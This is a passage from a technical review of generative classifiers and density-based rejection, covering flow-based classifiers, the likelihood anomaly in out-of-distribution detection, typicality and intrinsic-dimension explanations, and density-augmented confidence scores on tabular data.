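The largest posterior lies between $1/C$ and 1, so the last term can change the result by at most $\log C$, or 2.3 nats for ten classes. Ranking images by density is therefore almost the same as ranking them by their likelihood under the winning class. Neither ranking depends much on how close the second-best class is. For photographs, nearly all the information about ambiguity is in the small differences between the class likelihoods. The posterior preserves these differences, but they have little effect on the density.

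### Blends of two images

Fetaya and colleagues then tested whether density could flag inputs that mix two classes. They took pairs of images from different classes and blended each pair pixel by pixel in 100 different proportions. They used only pairs in which both original images were correctly classified and passed a density threshold. The threshold accepted every MNIST test image and 78.6 percent of CIFAR-10 test images.

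On MNIST, the density fell as the blend moved away from either original, and the posteriors of both original classes dropped quickly. Every blend passed the threshold in only 0.5 percent of 1,487 pairs. On CIFAR-10, blends had a slightly higher average likelihood than real images, and every blend from all 1,179 pairs passed. The threshold would thus have rejected about a fifth of real photographs and none of the blends. Choosing originals that had passed the threshold makes their blends somewhat more likely to pass, but the MNIST originals were chosen the same way, and the threshold did reject blends there.

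Lower contrast may be part of the explanation, since averaging two unrelated photographs in equal parts halves the variance of the pixel values, and flows tend to give low-contrast images a high likelihood.

In their summary of the experiment, Fetaya and colleagues say the classifier confidently classified ambiguous CIFAR-10 blends, so a posterior threshold would have accepted at least some of them. On average, the posterior shifted smoothly from one class to the other as the proportions changed, but this could happen even if the classifier switched abruptly between confident answers at a different proportion for each pair.

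A blend of a cat and a truck is also an unusual ambiguous input because no photograph looks like it, so rejecting it is partly novelty detection. A handwritten digit halfway between a 4 and a 9 could be quite common, and a good density model would then give it a high density, as at $x=0$ in the example with two normal distributions. The MNIST result therefore does not establish that density can be used to identify naturally ambiguous digits. The CIFAR-10 result is stronger evidence against using density to reject ambiguous inputs, because the blends were also unlike the training images and a density score still failed to flag them.

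To find out why the two datasets differed, Fetaya and colleagues pasted MNIST digits onto greyscale backgrounds from CIFAR-10. The digits stayed as easy to classify as before, but the images became much harder to model. The researchers also blurred some of the backgrounds to simplify them.

| Dataset | Accuracy | Bits per dimension |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 99% | 1.10 |
| Digits on strongly blurred backgrounds | 99% | 1.67 |
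| Digits on slightly blurred backgrounds | 99% | 3.30 |
| Digits on sharp backgrounds | 98% | 4.58 |
| CIFAR-10 | 84% | 3.53 |

With sharp backgrounds, the reweighted flow was 98 percent accurate, but blends again had likelihoods as high as those of real images. Low accuracy therefore cannot explain the failure on CIFAR-10. Fetaya and colleagues attribute the failure to the large amount of image detail unrelated to the class, such as the background or an animal's pose. A generative classifier can thus be nearly as accurate as a softmax network and still have a density that is useless for rejecting blends in selective classification.

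They also proved that even a nearly perfect conditional generative model can confidently misclassify slightly altered inputs that cannot be detected by their density under the model.

### A flow with an adjustable weight

*Training Normalizing Flows with the Information Bottleneck for Competitive Generative Classification* (Ardizzone et al., 2020) then made the balance between modelling images and predicting labels adjustable. It started from the information bottleneck, an objective that rewards a latent code for carrying information about the label and penalises it for carrying information about the image. A flow is invertible, so its code keeps everything about the image and the penalty is not well defined. Adding a very small amount of noise to the input makes the penalty well defined, because the code then loses a little information.

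Mackowiak, Köthe and colleagues (2020) scaled this method up to ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, in *Generative Classifiers as a Basis for Trustworthy Image Classification*. The loss has the form

$$\mathcal{L}=\mathcal{L}_X+\beta\,\mathcal{L}_Y$$

The image term $\mathcal{L}_X$ rewards high density regardless of class, and the label term $\mathcal{L}_Y$ is a cross-entropy like that of a softmax network. The weight $\beta$ sets the balance between the two terms. At $\beta=0$ the model is an ordinary flow with no classifier, and at $\beta=\infty$ the image term disappears.

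The reported values of $\mathcal{L}_X$ rise exactly in step with bits per dimension, so the image term appears to be averaged over an image's 150,528 pixel values. If so, $\beta=1$ is almost the same as Fetaya and colleagues' reweighting, and it gives the label roughly 150,000 times the weight it has under plain maximum likelihood.

The flow $f$ maps an image to a latent point $z=f(x)$, and each class $y$ has a Gaussian with unit variance around a learned centre $\mu_y$. The stretching factor in the change-of-variables formula is the same for every class, so it cancels in the posterior:

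$$p(y\mid x)=\frac{p(y)\,e^{-\lVert z-\mu_y\rVert^2/2}}{\sum_{y'}p(y')\,e^{-\lVert z-\mu_{y'}\rVert^2/2}}$$

Similar classes have centres close together, which builds some uncertainty into the model. If two centres are 2 apart, as in the example with $N(-1,1)$ and $N(1,1)$, the model's expected error rate when choosing between those classes is about 16 percent. For tabby cats and tiger cats, it was 20 percent. A classifier needs this kind of information for ambiguity rejection.

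The posterior does not help in the same way with unfamiliar inputs. The $\lVert z\rVert^2$ terms cancel in the log-odds between two classes, which makes the log-odds linear in $z$. A point far from both centres can therefore get a posterior close to 1, as in the ReLU networks covered by Hein and colleagues' theorem.

### Accuracy and confident errors on ImageNet

Mackowiak and colleagues based their flow's design on ResNet-50, a widely used softmax network, and compared the two. The flow has about three times as many parameters, however, and needs more than twice the computation per image.

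The experiments measured the overconfidence error, which is the error rate among predictions with a confidence of at least 99.7 percent, divided by 0.3 percent. If the probabilities were accurate, at most 0.3 percent of these predictions would be wrong. Multiplying the overconfidence error by 0.3 percent gives the selective risk at that confidence threshold. The last column in the table is the flow's accuracy divided by that of ResNet-50. At any coverage above this ratio, ResNet-50 must have the lower risk, provided that rejection never raises its risk above the full-coverage level.

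| Model | Accuracy | Bits per dimension | Overconfidence error | Risk at 99.7% confidence or more | ResNet-50 ahead above coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flow, $\beta=1$ | 67.30% | 4.34 | 3.87 | 1.2% | 0.87 |
| Flow, $\beta=2$ | 71.73% | 6.14 | 4.13 | 1.2% | 0.93 |
| Flow, $\beta=4$ | 73.69% | 8.72 | 4.31 | 1.3% | 0.95 |
| Flow, $\beta=8$ | 74.59% | 12.35 | 4.73 | 1.4% | 0.96 |
| Flow, $\beta=16$ | 75.54% | 17.43 | 4.15 | 1.2% | 0.98 |
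| Flow, $\beta=32$ | 76.18% | 22.68 | 4.94 | 1.5% | 0.98 |
| Flow, $\beta=\infty$ | 76.27% | 47.01 | 5.12 | 1.5% | 0.99 |
| ResNet-50 | 77.40% | – | 6.75 | 2.0% | – |

Raising $\beta$ brought the flow within about one point of ResNet-50 in accuracy but made it much worse at modelling images. The flow with no label term needed 2.59 bits per dimension. From $\beta=4$ upwards, it needed more than the 8 bits that an uncompressed pixel value takes. The most accurate versions are therefore poor models of images, although they are generative classifiers in form.

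At low $\beta$, the features before the final pooling step depended mostly on a patch about 64 pixels wide in a 224-pixel-wide image. At high $\beta$, they depended on an area about as wide as in ResNet-50. Mackowiak and colleagues suggest that local detail matters more than long-range structure for estimating likelihood. That fits Fetaya and colleagues' explanation, since much local detail has little to do with the class.

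The more accurate models generally had a higher overconfidence error. Among very confident predictions, the flow with $\beta=1$ was wrong 1.2 percent of the time and ResNet-50 2.0 percent. The less accurate flow thus seems to have lower risk at low coverage, but this is weak evidence that the risk-coverage curves cross, because neither the paper nor its appendix reports the coverage at the threshold.

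Suppose the flow reached 99.7 percent confidence on a tenth of the images and ResNet-50 reached it on three tenths. The two risks would then be measured at different coverages. If ResNet-50 classified only the tenth of images on which it was most confident, its risk might also be 1.2 percent or lower, and the two models could have identical risk-coverage curves.

The coverages seem to have differed. The appendix gives the average entropy of the posterior on unaltered images, which is higher when the probability is spread over more classes. It was 1.92 for the flow with $\beta=1$ and about 1.0 for ResNet-50, so the flow was generally less confident. Some of this difference probably reflects the flow's lower accuracy.

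Label smoothing may also have reduced the flow's coverage. To stop the class centres from drifting apart, Mackowiak and colleagues trained the flow with labels that put about 95 percent of the probability on the correct class and spread the rest over all the others. A flow that fitted these labels perfectly would never reach 99.7 percent confidence. The usual training of ResNet-50 does not smooth labels, which could account for some of the difference in overconfidence between the two models. Even at $\beta=\infty$, where the flow has no image term, its overconfidence error is well below ResNet-50's. Mackowiak and colleagues attribute this to the structure of the latent space, but their experiment does not separate the effect of that structure from the effect of label smoothing.

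Values of $\beta$ can be compared more reliably, because all the flows used the same smoothing. Overconfidence generally rose with $\beta$, and the exception at $\beta=16$ could be due to chance. If 10,000 of the 50,000 test images had passed the threshold at $\beta=1$, there would have been about 116 errors, and chance alone would typically shift the overconfidence error by about 0.4.

Other calibration measures gave less clear results. The expected calibration error was between 0.16 and 0.17 percent for every model, because it mostly reflected the hundreds of classes that get almost no probability for any given image. Better calibration would not guarantee a better risk-coverage curve, since the curve depends only on how predictions are ranked by confidence.

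### Density on corrupted photographs

Mackowiak and colleagues also used the flow's density to detect unusual images. Their detector rejected images whose density was unusually low or high compared with the training images. They tested it on ImageNet test photographs altered in 15 ways, including noise, blur and artificial weather, at five levels of severity. These are shifted inputs, since the alterations don't change an image's class, and the study did not test unknown classes. The table gives the AUROC in percent for some of the alterations.

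| Alteration | $\beta=0$ | $\beta=1$ | $\beta=2$ | $\beta=8$ | $\beta=\infty$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian noise | 94.9 | 95.3 | 94.8 | 89.3 | 39.5 |
| Defocus blur | 95.7 | 92.9 | 87.8 | 56.9 | 42.8 |
| Snow | 38.1 | 33.0 | 30.9 | 37.6 | 40.9 |
| Brightness | 44.7 | 43.5 | 44.1 | 45.1 | 44.3 |
| JPEG compression | 66.2 | 55.6 | 51.2 | 49.1 | 47.0 |
| Average of all 15 | 77.5 | 75.6 | 73.6 | 65.9 | 44.2 |

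The paper prints an average of 67.9 for $\beta=1$, but the 15 scores average 75.6. With the corrected average, detection gets steadily worse as $\beta$ rises. Even the best image models failed on some alterations. For example, photographs with artificial snow usually had more typical densities than unaltered ones. Tests of flows and other models trained without labels have produced similar failures.

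Mackowiak and colleagues considered $\beta=2$ the best compromise, with accuracy 5.7 points below ResNet-50's. That model's detector would improve the risk-coverage curve only if the classifier misclassified the rejected images more often than the accepted ones.

The flows also did worse than ResNet-50 at classifying the altered images, scoring between 83 and 99 on a standard measure of error under corruption (lower is better), compared with 78 for ResNet-50. Their uncertainty increased more, with entropy rising by 1.58 to 1.81, compared with 1.51 for ResNet-50. The added uncertainty would lower the risk after rejection only if it fell mainly on wrong answers, which the study did not test.

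### What later generative classifiers changed

Both studies cover the flows and autoregressive models of their time, and later models weakened two of their main findings. In *Score-Based Generative Classifiers*, Zimmermann, Schott and colleagues (2021) used a diffusion-type model, which learns to remove noise from images and takes the class label as an extra input. It was 95.04 percent accurate on CIFAR-10 at 3.11 bits per dimension, better on both measures than Fetaya and colleagues' flows. A comparable softmax network was 95.42 percent accurate. This difference is so small that the softmax network's higher accuracy guarantees it a lower risk only at coverage above about 99.6 percent.

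One entry in Zimmermann and colleagues' comparison table exaggerates the progress by listing the 67.30 percent accuracy of Mackowiak and colleagues' flow as a CIFAR-10 result, when it comes from the much harder ImageNet. For Ardizzone and colleagues, the table lists an accuracy of 89.73 percent on CIFAR-10 at 5.25 bits per dimension.

These models achieved high accuracy without giving the label more weight. Zimmermann and colleagues trained their model to maximise likelihood, and the more recent classifier in *Generative Classifiers Avoid Shortcut Solutions* likewise uses only the class-conditional generative loss, so the label is still worth at most $\log C$. Fetaya and colleagues explain why likelihood training may not produce a good classifier, but they do not prove that it cannot.

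Zimmermann and colleagues blended 500 pairs of CIFAR-10 images and found that the blends generally had lower likelihoods than the originals, the reverse of what Fetaya and colleagues had found. A density threshold might therefore reject some of these blends, but the study does not report how many blends or real photographs it would reject.

The conflict between image quality and accuracy persists in some kinds of model. *Your VAR Model is Secretly an Efficient and Explainable Generative Classifier* (2025) tested visual autoregressive models, which build an image from a sequence of tokens, on 100 ImageNet classes. Larger models generated better images but classified them much less accurately. The paper's explanation, similar to that of Fetaya and colleagues, is that the likelihood of each token depends on both the class and the structure of the image, and the structure accounts for more of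 that likelihood in larger models.

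## Tests of density as a detector of unknown-class images

A density threshold can reject unknown-class images if the model gives them lower density than familiar ones. Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2018), in *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?*, tested whether models do this by training them on one set of images and computing the likelihood of another. In several cases, the unfamiliar images had the higher likelihood.

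### The likelihood anomaly

The main experiment used Glow, the flow that Fetaya and colleagues later adapted as a classifier. Nalisnick and colleagues trained one copy on CIFAR-10 and another on Fashion-MNIST, small greyscale pictures of clothing. They tested the first on SVHN, photographs of house numbers, and the second on MNIST digits. The table gives average bits per dimension, where a lower number means a higher likelihood.

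| Training set | Training images | Test images from the same set | Test images from the other set |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fashion-MNIST | 2.902 | 2.958 | 1.833 (MNIST) |
| CIFAR-10 | 3.386 | 3.464 | 2.389 (SVHN) |

Over the 3,072 pixel values of an image, the gap in log-likelihood between the CIFAR-10 and SVHN test images is about 3,300 bits. The whole distribution of SVHN likelihoods was shifted upwards, so outliers do not explain the gap. A VAE and a PixelCNN, an autoregressive model, showed the same pattern on both pairs of datasets. Averaging the likelihoods of five separately trained Glow models barely changed the result. Early stopping would not have helped, because SVHN had the higher likelihood throughout training.

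Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2020) measured the effect as an AUROC in *Why Normalizing Flows Fail to Detect Out-of-Distribution Data*. The table gives their results for Glow as percentages. The third dataset, CelebA, is a set of celebrity photographs.

| Trained on | Tested against CelebA | Tested against CIFAR-10 | Tested against SVHN |
|---|---|---|---|
| CelebA | – | 69.1 | 6.4 |
| CIFAR-10 | 52.9 | – | 5.5 |
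| SVHN | 99.9 | 99.1 | – |

Reversing the score, so that the classifier rejects the most likely images, would raise the CIFAR-10 model's AUROC on SVHN to 94.5 percent but lower the SVHN model's AUROC on CIFAR-10 to 0.9 percent. A designer who doesn't know what the unknown classes will look like cannot tell whether to reject the most likely images or the least likely ones.

### Simple images and local patterns

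Nalisnick and colleagues first suspected the stretching factor in the change-of-variables formula, because this factor gave SVHN its advantage in Glow. They trained a version of Glow in which the factor is the same for every image, but SVHN still had the higher likelihood.

For this restricted flow, they approximated the log density by a quadratic around the average image, which is roughly the same in both datasets. The log density curves downwards from there, so images closer to the average get a higher value. Under a one-dimensional standard normal distribution, for example, data with mean 0 and variance 1 have an average log density of $-1.42$, while data with mean 0 and variance 0.25 have $-1.04$. SVHN's pixel values vary less than CIFAR-10's in all three colour channels, so the approximation predicts a higher likelihood for SVHN whatever the flow's parameters.

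Moving pixel values towards mid-grey raised the likelihood of both datasets, as this explanation predicts. Single-colour images had the highest likelihood, at 0.589 bits per dimension.

Other researchers have proposed related causes. As Kirichenko and colleagues summarise this work, Ren and colleagues blamed background pixels, which dominate the likelihood, and Serrà and colleagues found that simpler datasets get higher likelihoods. Kirichenko and colleagues describe a mechanism that could produce both effects. Flows such as Glow consist largely of coupling layers, which leave one part of the image, $x_a$, unchanged and use it to transform the rest, $x_b$:

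$$y_b=\big(x_b+t(x_a)\big)\odot e^{s(x_a)}$$

A neural network computes the shift $t$ and the log-scale $s$. The layer adds the sum of the values of $s$ to the log-likelihood, so training pushes the scales up. But a large scale also moves the latent point away from the centre of its Gaussian, which lowers the likelihood, unless $-t(x_a)$ closely predicts $x_b$. If the prediction misses a pixel by 0.1, a scale of 10 gives a latent value of 1 and adds 2.3 nats. If it misses by 0.01, a scale of 100 gives the same latent value and adds 4.6 nats.

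Neighbouring pixels usually have similar colours, so a network can closely predict the pixels of any smooth image, whatever it shows. In a flow trained only on clothing, the coupling layers predicted the missing pixels of handwritten digits well. Large patches of one colour, common in simple images and backgrounds, are the easiest to predict.

To test the mechanism, Kirichenko and colleagues forced the prediction network to pass its information through a narrow bottleneck. With a bottleneck of 10 or 50 numbers, a flow trained on Fashion-MNIST gave clothing a much higher likelihood than digits, without lowering the likelihood of clothing. The same change helped on CelebA, but SVHN images still received a slightly higher likelihood than the faces. Local prediction seems to be a large part of the cause, but not all of it.

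They also trained flows to raise the likelihood of one dataset and lower that of another. These flows separated CIFAR-10 from SVHN cleanly, so ordinary flows can represent the difference, and SVHN's lower variance does not force them to give it a higher likelihood. However, a flow trained to separate CIFAR-10 from CelebA still gave SVHN about the same likelihood as CIFAR-10, so training against one unknown class did not enable it to detect another.

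### Typical sets, estimation error and low dimension

These experiments leave open whether a perfect density model would also fail. *Detecting Out-of-Distribution Inputs to Deep Generative Models Using Typicality* (2019) builds on the fact that, in many dimensions, the region of highest density can contain almost no probability. For a standard normal distribution in 3,072 dimensions, the log density is about 1,536 nats higher at the origin than at a typical sample, but nearly all samples lie about 55 units from the origin. The region that contains nearly all the samples is called the typical set. On this account, SVHN images could have a high density under the true distribution of CIFAR-10 but almost never occur in it.

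Zhang, Goldstein and Ranganath (2021), in *Understanding Failures in Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Generative Models*, found it implausible that the true CIFAR-10 distribution could produce SVHN images, because no test could then separate the two datasets without error. They would not expect even infinitely many samples from CIFAR-10 to include a house number, although they concede that nobody can test this.

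They also consider the typical set an arbitrary boundary. Suppose a coin lands heads 75 percent of the time. In 100 tosses, the sequence of all heads is about 850 billion times as probable as any particular sequence with 75 heads, but the typical set excludes it. Replacing one of the 75-head sequences in the set with the all-heads sequence gives a set of the same size with a higher total probability.

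Zhang and colleagues instead blame estimation error for density's failure to detect unfamiliar images, and show that a small error is enough. Their example has a million familiar images, all equally likely, and 10,000 unfamiliar images whose true probability is zero. If a model moves 1 percent of the probability to the unfamiliar images, spread evenly, each becomes slightly more probable than any familiar one. The average log-likelihood of familiar images falls by only 0.01 nats, and 99 percent of the images the model generates are still familiar. With 100 unfamiliar images, the same thing happens with a drop of only 0.0001 nats. Good samples and good held-out likelihood are therefore weak evidence that a model's density will work for rejecting unfamiliar images.

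*Unsupervised Out-of-Distribution Detection with Batch Normalization* (2019) had already attributed the failures of likelihood to badly specified models. In its simple example, the best-fitting normal distribution peaks at a value highly atypical of the data. *Further Analysis of Outlier Detection with Deep Generative Models* (2020) argued instead that these failures are not clear proof of a miscalibrated model, because a generalised typicality test worked well on the usual benchmarks. Zhang and colleagues answer that such tests may work by correcting the model's errors, since a wrongly inflated likelihood is also far from the average. The success of a typicality test is therefore compatible with both explanations.

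*A Geometric Explanation of the Likelihood OOD Detection Paradox* (Kamkari, Ross and colleagues, 2024) explains why the anomaly tends to occur with simple images. It relies on local intrinsic dimension, the number of independent directions in which an image can change without leaving the region where the model concentrates its probability. Suppose a model of three-dimensional data puts 99.9 percent of its probability on a thin sheet and 0.1 percent on a thin thread. Each is a Gaussian, with a standard deviation of 1 in the sheet's two long directions and the thread's one, and 0.0001 in the other directions. The density at the centre of the thread is then ten times that at the centre of the sheet, even though only one sample in a thousand comes from the thread.

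Simple images can vary in fewer ways, so they fill little volume, and their density can be high although the model almost never generates them. Images more complex than the training data fill a large volume, so if their density were as high, they would appear among the model's samples. As expected, a flow trained on clothing gave digits a higher likelihood but a lower intrinsic dimension than clothing, and the two values together separated the datasets.

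Kamkari and colleagues reject poor fit as the cause, partly because the flow's own samples had lower likelihoods than the unfamiliar images. But the same is true in Zhang and colleagues' example, where nearly all samples are familiar images and each of those is less probable than any unfamiliar image. The two explanations are compatible because a small error in total probability can produce a very high density wherever the volume is small enough.

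### Repairs and what they need

Ren and colleagues' likelihood ratio uses a second generative model, trained on perturbed copies of the training images, to capture the background. The score subtracts its log-likelihood from the main model's:

$$s(x)=\log p_\theta(x)-\log p_{bg}(x)$$

The ratio of the model's density to the background model's density resembles the density ratio in the optimal reject rule, with the background model replacing the unknown $p_{out}$. Zhang and colleagues note that such a ratio is optimal only if the model used for $p_{out}$ is correct.

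Serrà and colleagues' complexity correction replaces the background model with an image compressor. Compressing an image to $L(x)$ bits implicitly assigns it a probability of $2^{-L(x)}$, so the score becomes $\log_2 p_\theta(x)+L(x)$. For example, if the compressor used 5.0 bits per dimension for CIFAR-10 and 3.5 for SVHN, the average scores under Nalisnick and colleagues' Glow would be 1.54 and 1.11, which correctly ranks CIFAR-10 higher.

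The two-sided typicality test computes the average log-likelihood of the training images and rejects inputs whose log-likelihood is too far above or below that average. It requires no second model. The 2019 paper applied the test to batches of images from the same source. With Glow trained on SVHN and batches of two, it rejected 98 percent of CIFAR-10 batches and 1 percent of SVHN batches, but flows trained on SVHN already detect CIFAR-10 images well without correcting the likelihood. With Glow trained on CelebA, the likelihoods of CIFAR-10 images peaked at nearly the same value as those of the faces, and no threshold could separate them.

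A selective classifier must also decide on one input at a time. Kirichenko and colleagues point out that real inputs rarely arrive in batches that are entirely familiar or entirely unfamiliar. A trained model's typical set may also differ from that of the true distribution. On synthetic data, *Testing for Typicality with Respect to an Ensemble of Learned Distributions* (2020) found that the two sets often overlapped little, even when the family of models included the true distribution. It proposes training several models and accepting only inputs that are typical under all of them.

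Likelihood regret, from the 2020 paper of that name, requires separate training on each test image, with regularization to limit the fit. This makes it slow for a classifier that must answer quickly.

Diffusion reconstruction adds noise to an image, removes the noise with a diffusion model trained on familiar images, and measures how far the result is from the original. Kamkari and colleagues tested a version by Graham and colleagues that measures this distance with LPIPS, a pretrained network that compares images by their features. This version therefore uses information from outside the diffusion model.

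Kamkari and colleagues' method rejects an image if either its likelihood or its intrinsic dimension falls below its own threshold. For a flow, the estimated dimension is the number of independent directions in which a small change to the latent point noticeably changes the image, with the cut-off for "noticeably" set from the training images alone. For a diffusion model, the method adds slight noise to the image many times and records the direction in which the model would move each noisy copy. These directions point back towards the region of familiar images, so subtracting the number of independent ones from the number of pixel values gives the dimension.

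They tested several of these scores on the same trained flow and the same diffusion model. The table gives AUROC in percent, with the training set first in each pair.

| Score | Fashion-MNIST / MNIST | CIFAR-10 / SVHN | CIFAR-10 / CelebA | SVHN / CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flow: likelihood | 7.3 | 6.3 | 39.1 | 98.7 |
| Flow: likelihood ratio | 66.6 | 29.9 | 39.6 | 30.2 |
| Flow: complexity correction | 93.9 | 83.5 | 47.9 | 77.1 |
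| Flow: two thresholds | 95.1 | 93.6 | 65.5 | 98.7 |
| Diffusion: likelihood | 24.0 | 6.4 | 36.0 | 99.6 |
| Diffusion: reconstruction | 97.0 | 87.6 | 63.0 | 98.4 |
| Diffusion: two thresholds | 91.2 | 94.4 | 64.8 | 99.6 |

The likelihood ratio and the complexity correction improved detection on most of the hard pairs but made it much worse on the easy pair in the last column. Earlier studies often left out such pairs because plain likelihood already handles them, which hid this drop. None of the scores in the table did well with CelebA as the unknown data. A normalized autoencoder, an energy-based model designed for detection, reached 88.7 percent on that pair but generated worse images.

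The two-threshold results are optimistic because, for each false-alarm rate, Kamkari and colleagues scored the method with the pair of thresholds that caught the most unfamiliar images. A real user would have to choose the pair without seeing those images. Under this scoring, the method can't do worse than likelihood alone, because setting the dimension threshold low enough to reject nothing gives the plain likelihood test.

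### Detectors based on generative models and on classifiers

Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) argue in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* that a density model that fits the data more closely need not detect unfamiliar inputs better. In their example, familiar inputs follow $N(0,1)$ and unfamiliar ones $N(2,1)$. Detection by the exact density has an AUROC of 85.5 percent, because it also rejects familiar inputs on the far left, where unfamiliar ones almost never occur. A normal model centred very far to the left fits the data very poorly but has an AUROC of 92.1 percent.

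An image model that fits worse can also detect better. Zhang and colleagues treated a trained Glow as the true distribution and briefly trained a second Glow on 40,000 of its samples. The second model fit worse, at 3.67 bits per dimension against 3.45, but its AUROC against CelebA was 98 percent, compared with 96 percent for the first model. Li and colleagues found no consistent link between likelihood and detection among flows of different sizes trained on CelebA. When they fitted a density to a classifier's features instead, detection improved steadily as they made the fit worse. The training loss of a Diffusion Transformer, a much newer image generator, also failed as a detector.

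Detectors built on classifiers have different weaknesses. Li and colleagues tested 14 ImageNet classifiers with scores based on the logits, including the softmax response. Thresholds that accepted 95 percent of familiar images also accepted, on average, more than 60 percent of unfamiliar ones. The classifiers assigned some unfamiliar images to a known class with high confidence, but had low confidence on familiar photographs that fit several labels.

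Scores based on a network's internal features avoid the second problem but depend on which features the network has learned. A network can classify airplanes, cats and trucks without learning what distinguishes cats from dogs. When a network was trained on those three classes and dogs were the unknown class, a distance in its feature space had an AUROC of only 53.7 percent.

To estimate how much information the features contain, Li and colleagues trained a linear classifier on both familiar and unfamiliar images. No real detector could be trained this way. Even with features from a very large vision transformer pretrained on internet-scale data, the classifier's AUROC on a difficult ImageNet test was more than 5 points short of perfect. They call this shortfall irreducible, although a nonlinear classifier might reduce it.

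Neither density-based nor classifier-based detectors are reliable across unknown classes, and these studies do not establish which kind is better. Kamkari and colleagues tested no classifier-based detectors, and they used small images, so their results are not comparable with Li and colleagues' ImageNet results. Li and colleagues observe that the plain softmax response remains competitive with more elaborate classifier-based scores. A generative model's density, however, must be corrected before it is useful even for distinguishing CIFAR-10 from SVHN.

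### From detection AUROC to selective risk

Even a perfect detector can leave the selective risk high, because AUROC in these tests does not depend on whether the classifier's answers are right. Suppose a test set has 80 known-class inputs, 72 of which the classifier gets right, and 20 unknown-class inputs. Score D ranks every known-class input above every unknown-class one but orders the known-class inputs at random. Score E puts the 72 correctly classified inputs first, then the unknown-class inputs, and the 8 misclassified known-class inputs last.

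| | Score D | Score E |
|---|---|---|
| Detection AUROC | 100% | 90% |
| Selective risk at coverage 0.5 | 0.10 | 0 |
| Selective risk at coverage 0.7 | 0.10 | 0 |
| Selective risk at coverage 0.8 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| Selective risk at coverage 1.0 | 0.28 | 0.28 |

Score E reaches the perfect-ordering bound at every coverage, even though it loses 10 points of AUROC because it ranks misclassified inputs below unknown-class ones. Answering either kind of input produces an error. On photographs, a density that detected unknown classes perfectly would probably behave more like score D than score E, because the density contains so little information about which known class is correct.

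Unlike selective risk, AUROC is also unaffected by how common unknown-class inputs are. The next table compares two detectors that both accept 95 percent of known-class inputs. One accepts 60 percent of unknown-class inputs, close to the average in Li and colleagues' tests, and the other accepts 20 percent. The classifier gets 90 percent of the accepted known-class inputs right in every case.

| Share of unknown-class inputs | Risk if 60% of them pass | Risk if 20% of them pass |
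|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.106 | 0.102 |
| 20% | 0.223 | 0.145 |
| 50% | 0.448 | 0.257 |

The better detector cuts the risk by more than 40 percent when half the inputs belong to unknown classes. When only 1 percent do, it lowers the risk by 0.004. Keeping the worse detector and raising the classifier's accuracy from 90 to 91 percent would then lower the risk by more than twice as much.

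## Experiments that combine class probabilities with density

A confidence score can combine density with the class posterior. The most direct way to measure what density adds is to change only the score of a single generative classifier, so that full-coverage accuracy stays the same. Detavernier and De Bock (2026), in *Robustness Quantification and Uncertainty Quantification*, ran this test on 14 tabular datasets with 148 to 3,000 examples each. None of the datasets contained unknown classes, so every error was an ordinary misclassification.

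### One generative classifier, several scores

The two classifiers were naive Bayes and generative forests, which are ensembles of decision trees. Both model the joint probability $p(x,y)$ of an input and a class. Two confidence scores use posteriors but not density. The first is the largest posterior. The second is the entropy of the averaged posteriors of ten models trained on resampled data, with low entropy meaning high confidence.

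The joint score measures how much of the model's joint distribution one could replace before the answer changed. The most damaging replacement puts its whole share $\varepsilon$ on the input in question, paired with the second most probable class $y_2$. The answer changes once $\varepsilon$ exceeds $(1-\varepsilon)\Delta$, so the score is

$$r=\frac{\Delta}{1+\Delta},\qquad \Delta=p(x,\hat y)-p(x,y_2)=p(x)\,\big[\,p(\hat y\mid x)-p(y_2\mid x)\,\big]$$

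This score ranks inputs by the density $p(x)$ times the margin between the top two posteriors. The features are discrete, so $p(x)$ is a probability. An input with a density of $10^{-6}$ and a margin of 0.98 ranks below one with a density of $10^{-4}$ and a margin of 0.02, even though the second input's top two classes are nearly tied.

The local score applies the same idea to the model's individual parameters, such as the probability of one feature value within one class. Replacing 1 percent of a distribution can raise a parameter elevenfold, from 0.001 to 0.011, but can raise a parameter of 0.5 only to 0.505. Answers that depend on rare feature values are therefore easier to overturn and get lower scores.

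The table gives areas under the accuracy-rejection curve, which equal one minus the AURC, so higher is better. The means are computed from the published figures.

| Classifier and data | Largest posterior | Entropy over ten models | Joint score | Local score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Naive Bayes, Adult | 0.919 | 0.919 | 0.747 | 0.889 |
| Naive Bayes, SPECT Heart | 0.946 | 0.950 | 0.574 | 0.892 |
| Naive Bayes, mean of 14 datasets | 0.893 | 0.896 | 0.833 | 0.887 |
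| Forests, Student Performance Math | 0.777 | 0.875 | 0.932 | 0.962 |
| Forests, mean of 14 datasets | 0.847 | 0.879 | 0.861 | 0.896 |

For naive Bayes, the joint score beat the largest posterior on only two datasets. On SPECT Heart, the joint score was worse than random ordering. Random ordering would have an average area equal to the classifier's accuracy, which must be at least 69 percent for the largest posterior to reach its area of 0.946.

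For the forests, the joint score beat the largest posterior on ten datasets, but the forests' posteriors were poor. The joint score beat the entropy over ten forests on only four datasets. On Student Performance Math, a score based on how much the ten forests disagreed, which did not use density, reached 0.938, slightly above the joint score.

The local score had the highest area of the eight scores tested on 6 of 14 datasets for naive Bayes and on 7 of 14 for the forests. Some of these margins are very small. On Lymphography, which has about 59 test examples, naive Bayes with the local score led by 0.002. For naive Bayes, the local score's mean area over all 14 datasets was below that of the plain posterior.

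Density should be more useful where the posterior is badly estimated. To test this, Detavernier and De Bock trained naive Bayes on only 50 examples, after replacing each feature value, with probability 0.2, by a different value chosen at random. The local score then won on 9 of 14 datasets. The joint score was still worse than the posterior on average, but the gap shrank from 0.060 to 0.028.

They also took a weighted average of each input's rank under an entropy score and its rank under the joint or local score, choosing the weight on the training data. They report that the combination won in most cases, but many of these wins are ties in which the weight was 0 or 1, making the combination identical to one of its two scores. For naive Bayes, the combination beat both of its scores on eight datasets when it used the joint score and on four when it used the local score. For the forests, it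 beat both on one dataset with the joint score and two with the local score. Only one of these 15 gains exceeded 0.01.

For the forests and the joint score, the weight that worked best on the test data was strictly between 0 and 1 on 13 of 14 datasets, but choosing weights using the training data did not find these better values.

### Densities fitted to a network's features

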